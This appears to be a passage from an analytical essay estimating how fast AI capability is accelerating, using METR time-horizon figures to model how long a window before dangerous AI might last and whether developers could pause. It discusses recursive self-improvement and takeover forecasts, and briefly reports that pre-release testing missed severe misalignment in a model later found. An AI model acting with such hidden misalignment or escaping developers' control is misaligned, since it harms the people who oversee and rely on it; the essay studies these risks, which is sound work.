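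The published part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

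Christiano expected that AI would also be able to greatly speed up alignment research at about that point. If alignment work has not sped up as much as capabilities work, the feedback loop Carlsmith fears is ahead of the one he hopes for.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The precaution is sensible, but it means that people who might want to slow AI down have to rely on a summary. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

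### How long the window might last

If time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the earlier formula for the time spent in the window also gives the time left before AI reaches D:

months left = log₂(danger horizon / present horizon) × doubling time

The danger horizon is the time horizon of an AI that has just reached D. No one knows its value, and time horizon does not measure danger. The figures used below, 170 hours (about a month of full-time work) and 2,000 hours (about a year), are invented to show how the calculation works.

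At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 27 hours to 170 hours takes about 10 months (2.65 doublings), and going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours takes about 22 months (6.2 doublings). Making the danger horizon nearly twelve times as long therefore adds only about a year, so people who disagree widely about how capable a dangerous AI must be can still disagree only modestly about when it will arrive.

The table adds two variations. One assumes that progress becomes twice as fast. The other starts from three hours instead of 27, because OpenAI's agents completed a little under half of the real research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

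| Invented danger horizon | From 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | From 27 hours, doubling every 1.8 months | From 3 hours, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 hours | 10 months | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months | 11 months | 34 months |

If the estimate of the present horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the amount ErnestScribbler considered, each figure in the first column moves by about four months. Acceleration would change the figures more. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, AI would reach 170 hours in about 9 months and 2,000 hours in about 17. All the doublings together would take no more than 36 months, so AI would reach any danger horizon, however long, within three years. Real progress would run into some limit before that, such as a shortage of chips, but nobody knows whether the limit is above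 or below D.

The formula gives the length of the window only if AI is already useful enough. If U were 100 hours and D were 170, the window would open in about seven months and close less than three months later. If D is no higher than U, as Yudkowsky believes, the same calculation gives only the time left before disaster becomes possible. Developers also have unreleased models that are ahead of the public ones, and that lead has to be subtracted from every figure in the table.

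The danger horizon shouldn't be taken literally for another reason. An AI might become dangerous without completing a very long task, if thousands of copies each did a short one. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up, but an attack on many companies at once could consist of such problems. Conversely, a long horizon might not make a model dangerous, since it could write software for a year without supervision and still be unable to win over any officials.

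In 2021 Yudkowsky forecast that the period when only a few actors had AGI would last three months to two years at best, and that AI would go from roughly human-level to able to destroy the world in less than five years. The illustrative figures of 10 and 22 months fit within the second forecast but don't test it, because the danger horizons are made up. Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag is more relevant to the first forecast, and is at the bottom of Yudkowsky's range. But it concerns present models, which may not be AGI in Yudkowsky's sense, and the lag could grow or shrink.

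### Whether developers could halt in time

Developers can use Carlsmith's sweet spot only if they recognise that they are in it and then stop improving their models, or at least slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. He expects this would probably go very badly, but points out that the laboratories could choose to stop, or that others could stop them.

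Recognising the moment is already difficult. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR can at least use benchmarks and internal records to estimate whether that threshold has been met. D has no such measure, and Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not detect misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5.

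Slow detection also reduces the time left to stop these systems. Seven months passed between the January break-in and its discovery, and at METR's current rate, time horizons would have nearly quadrupled in that time. A developer that learned of a decisive warning sign seven months late would be responding to a model two generations of capability behind the ones it was running.

Small organisations can halt when they want to. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. This is a good model for a pause because it had a stated reason and conditions for ending it. But AISI doesn't sell AI, and no competitor gained anything while it waited.

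A company that stops alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. If it is three months ahead of the best open-weight model and stops for six, other people will be using a more capable model than any it has for the last three months, and its closed competitors will probably have passed it sooner. If open-weight developers had been learning from the leader's products, they might slow down too, which would extend the lead somewhat. Anthropic says it supports coordinated and verifiable pacing of AI development, partly to give safety research time to catch up. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate of the company's speed amid wider calls for a slowdown.

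A halt would also have to cover running models, not just training them. A company could stop building new models and still run ten thousand copies of its present one, or give each copy more computing time per task. If D depends partly on the number of copies, a model could cross it after its developer had stopped training. Inspectors would therefore have to check the computing power used for both activities, and companies would have to accept a limit on running models, which is how they earn money.

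Slowing down may be easier to agree on than stopping, and it would still help. If all the leading developers halved their pace, a 10-month window would last about 19 months. But they would have to act soon. The G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to agree his compact is about 11 months away, and at the current rate public models would by then have a time horizon of about 225 hours, past the lower of the two invented danger horizons.
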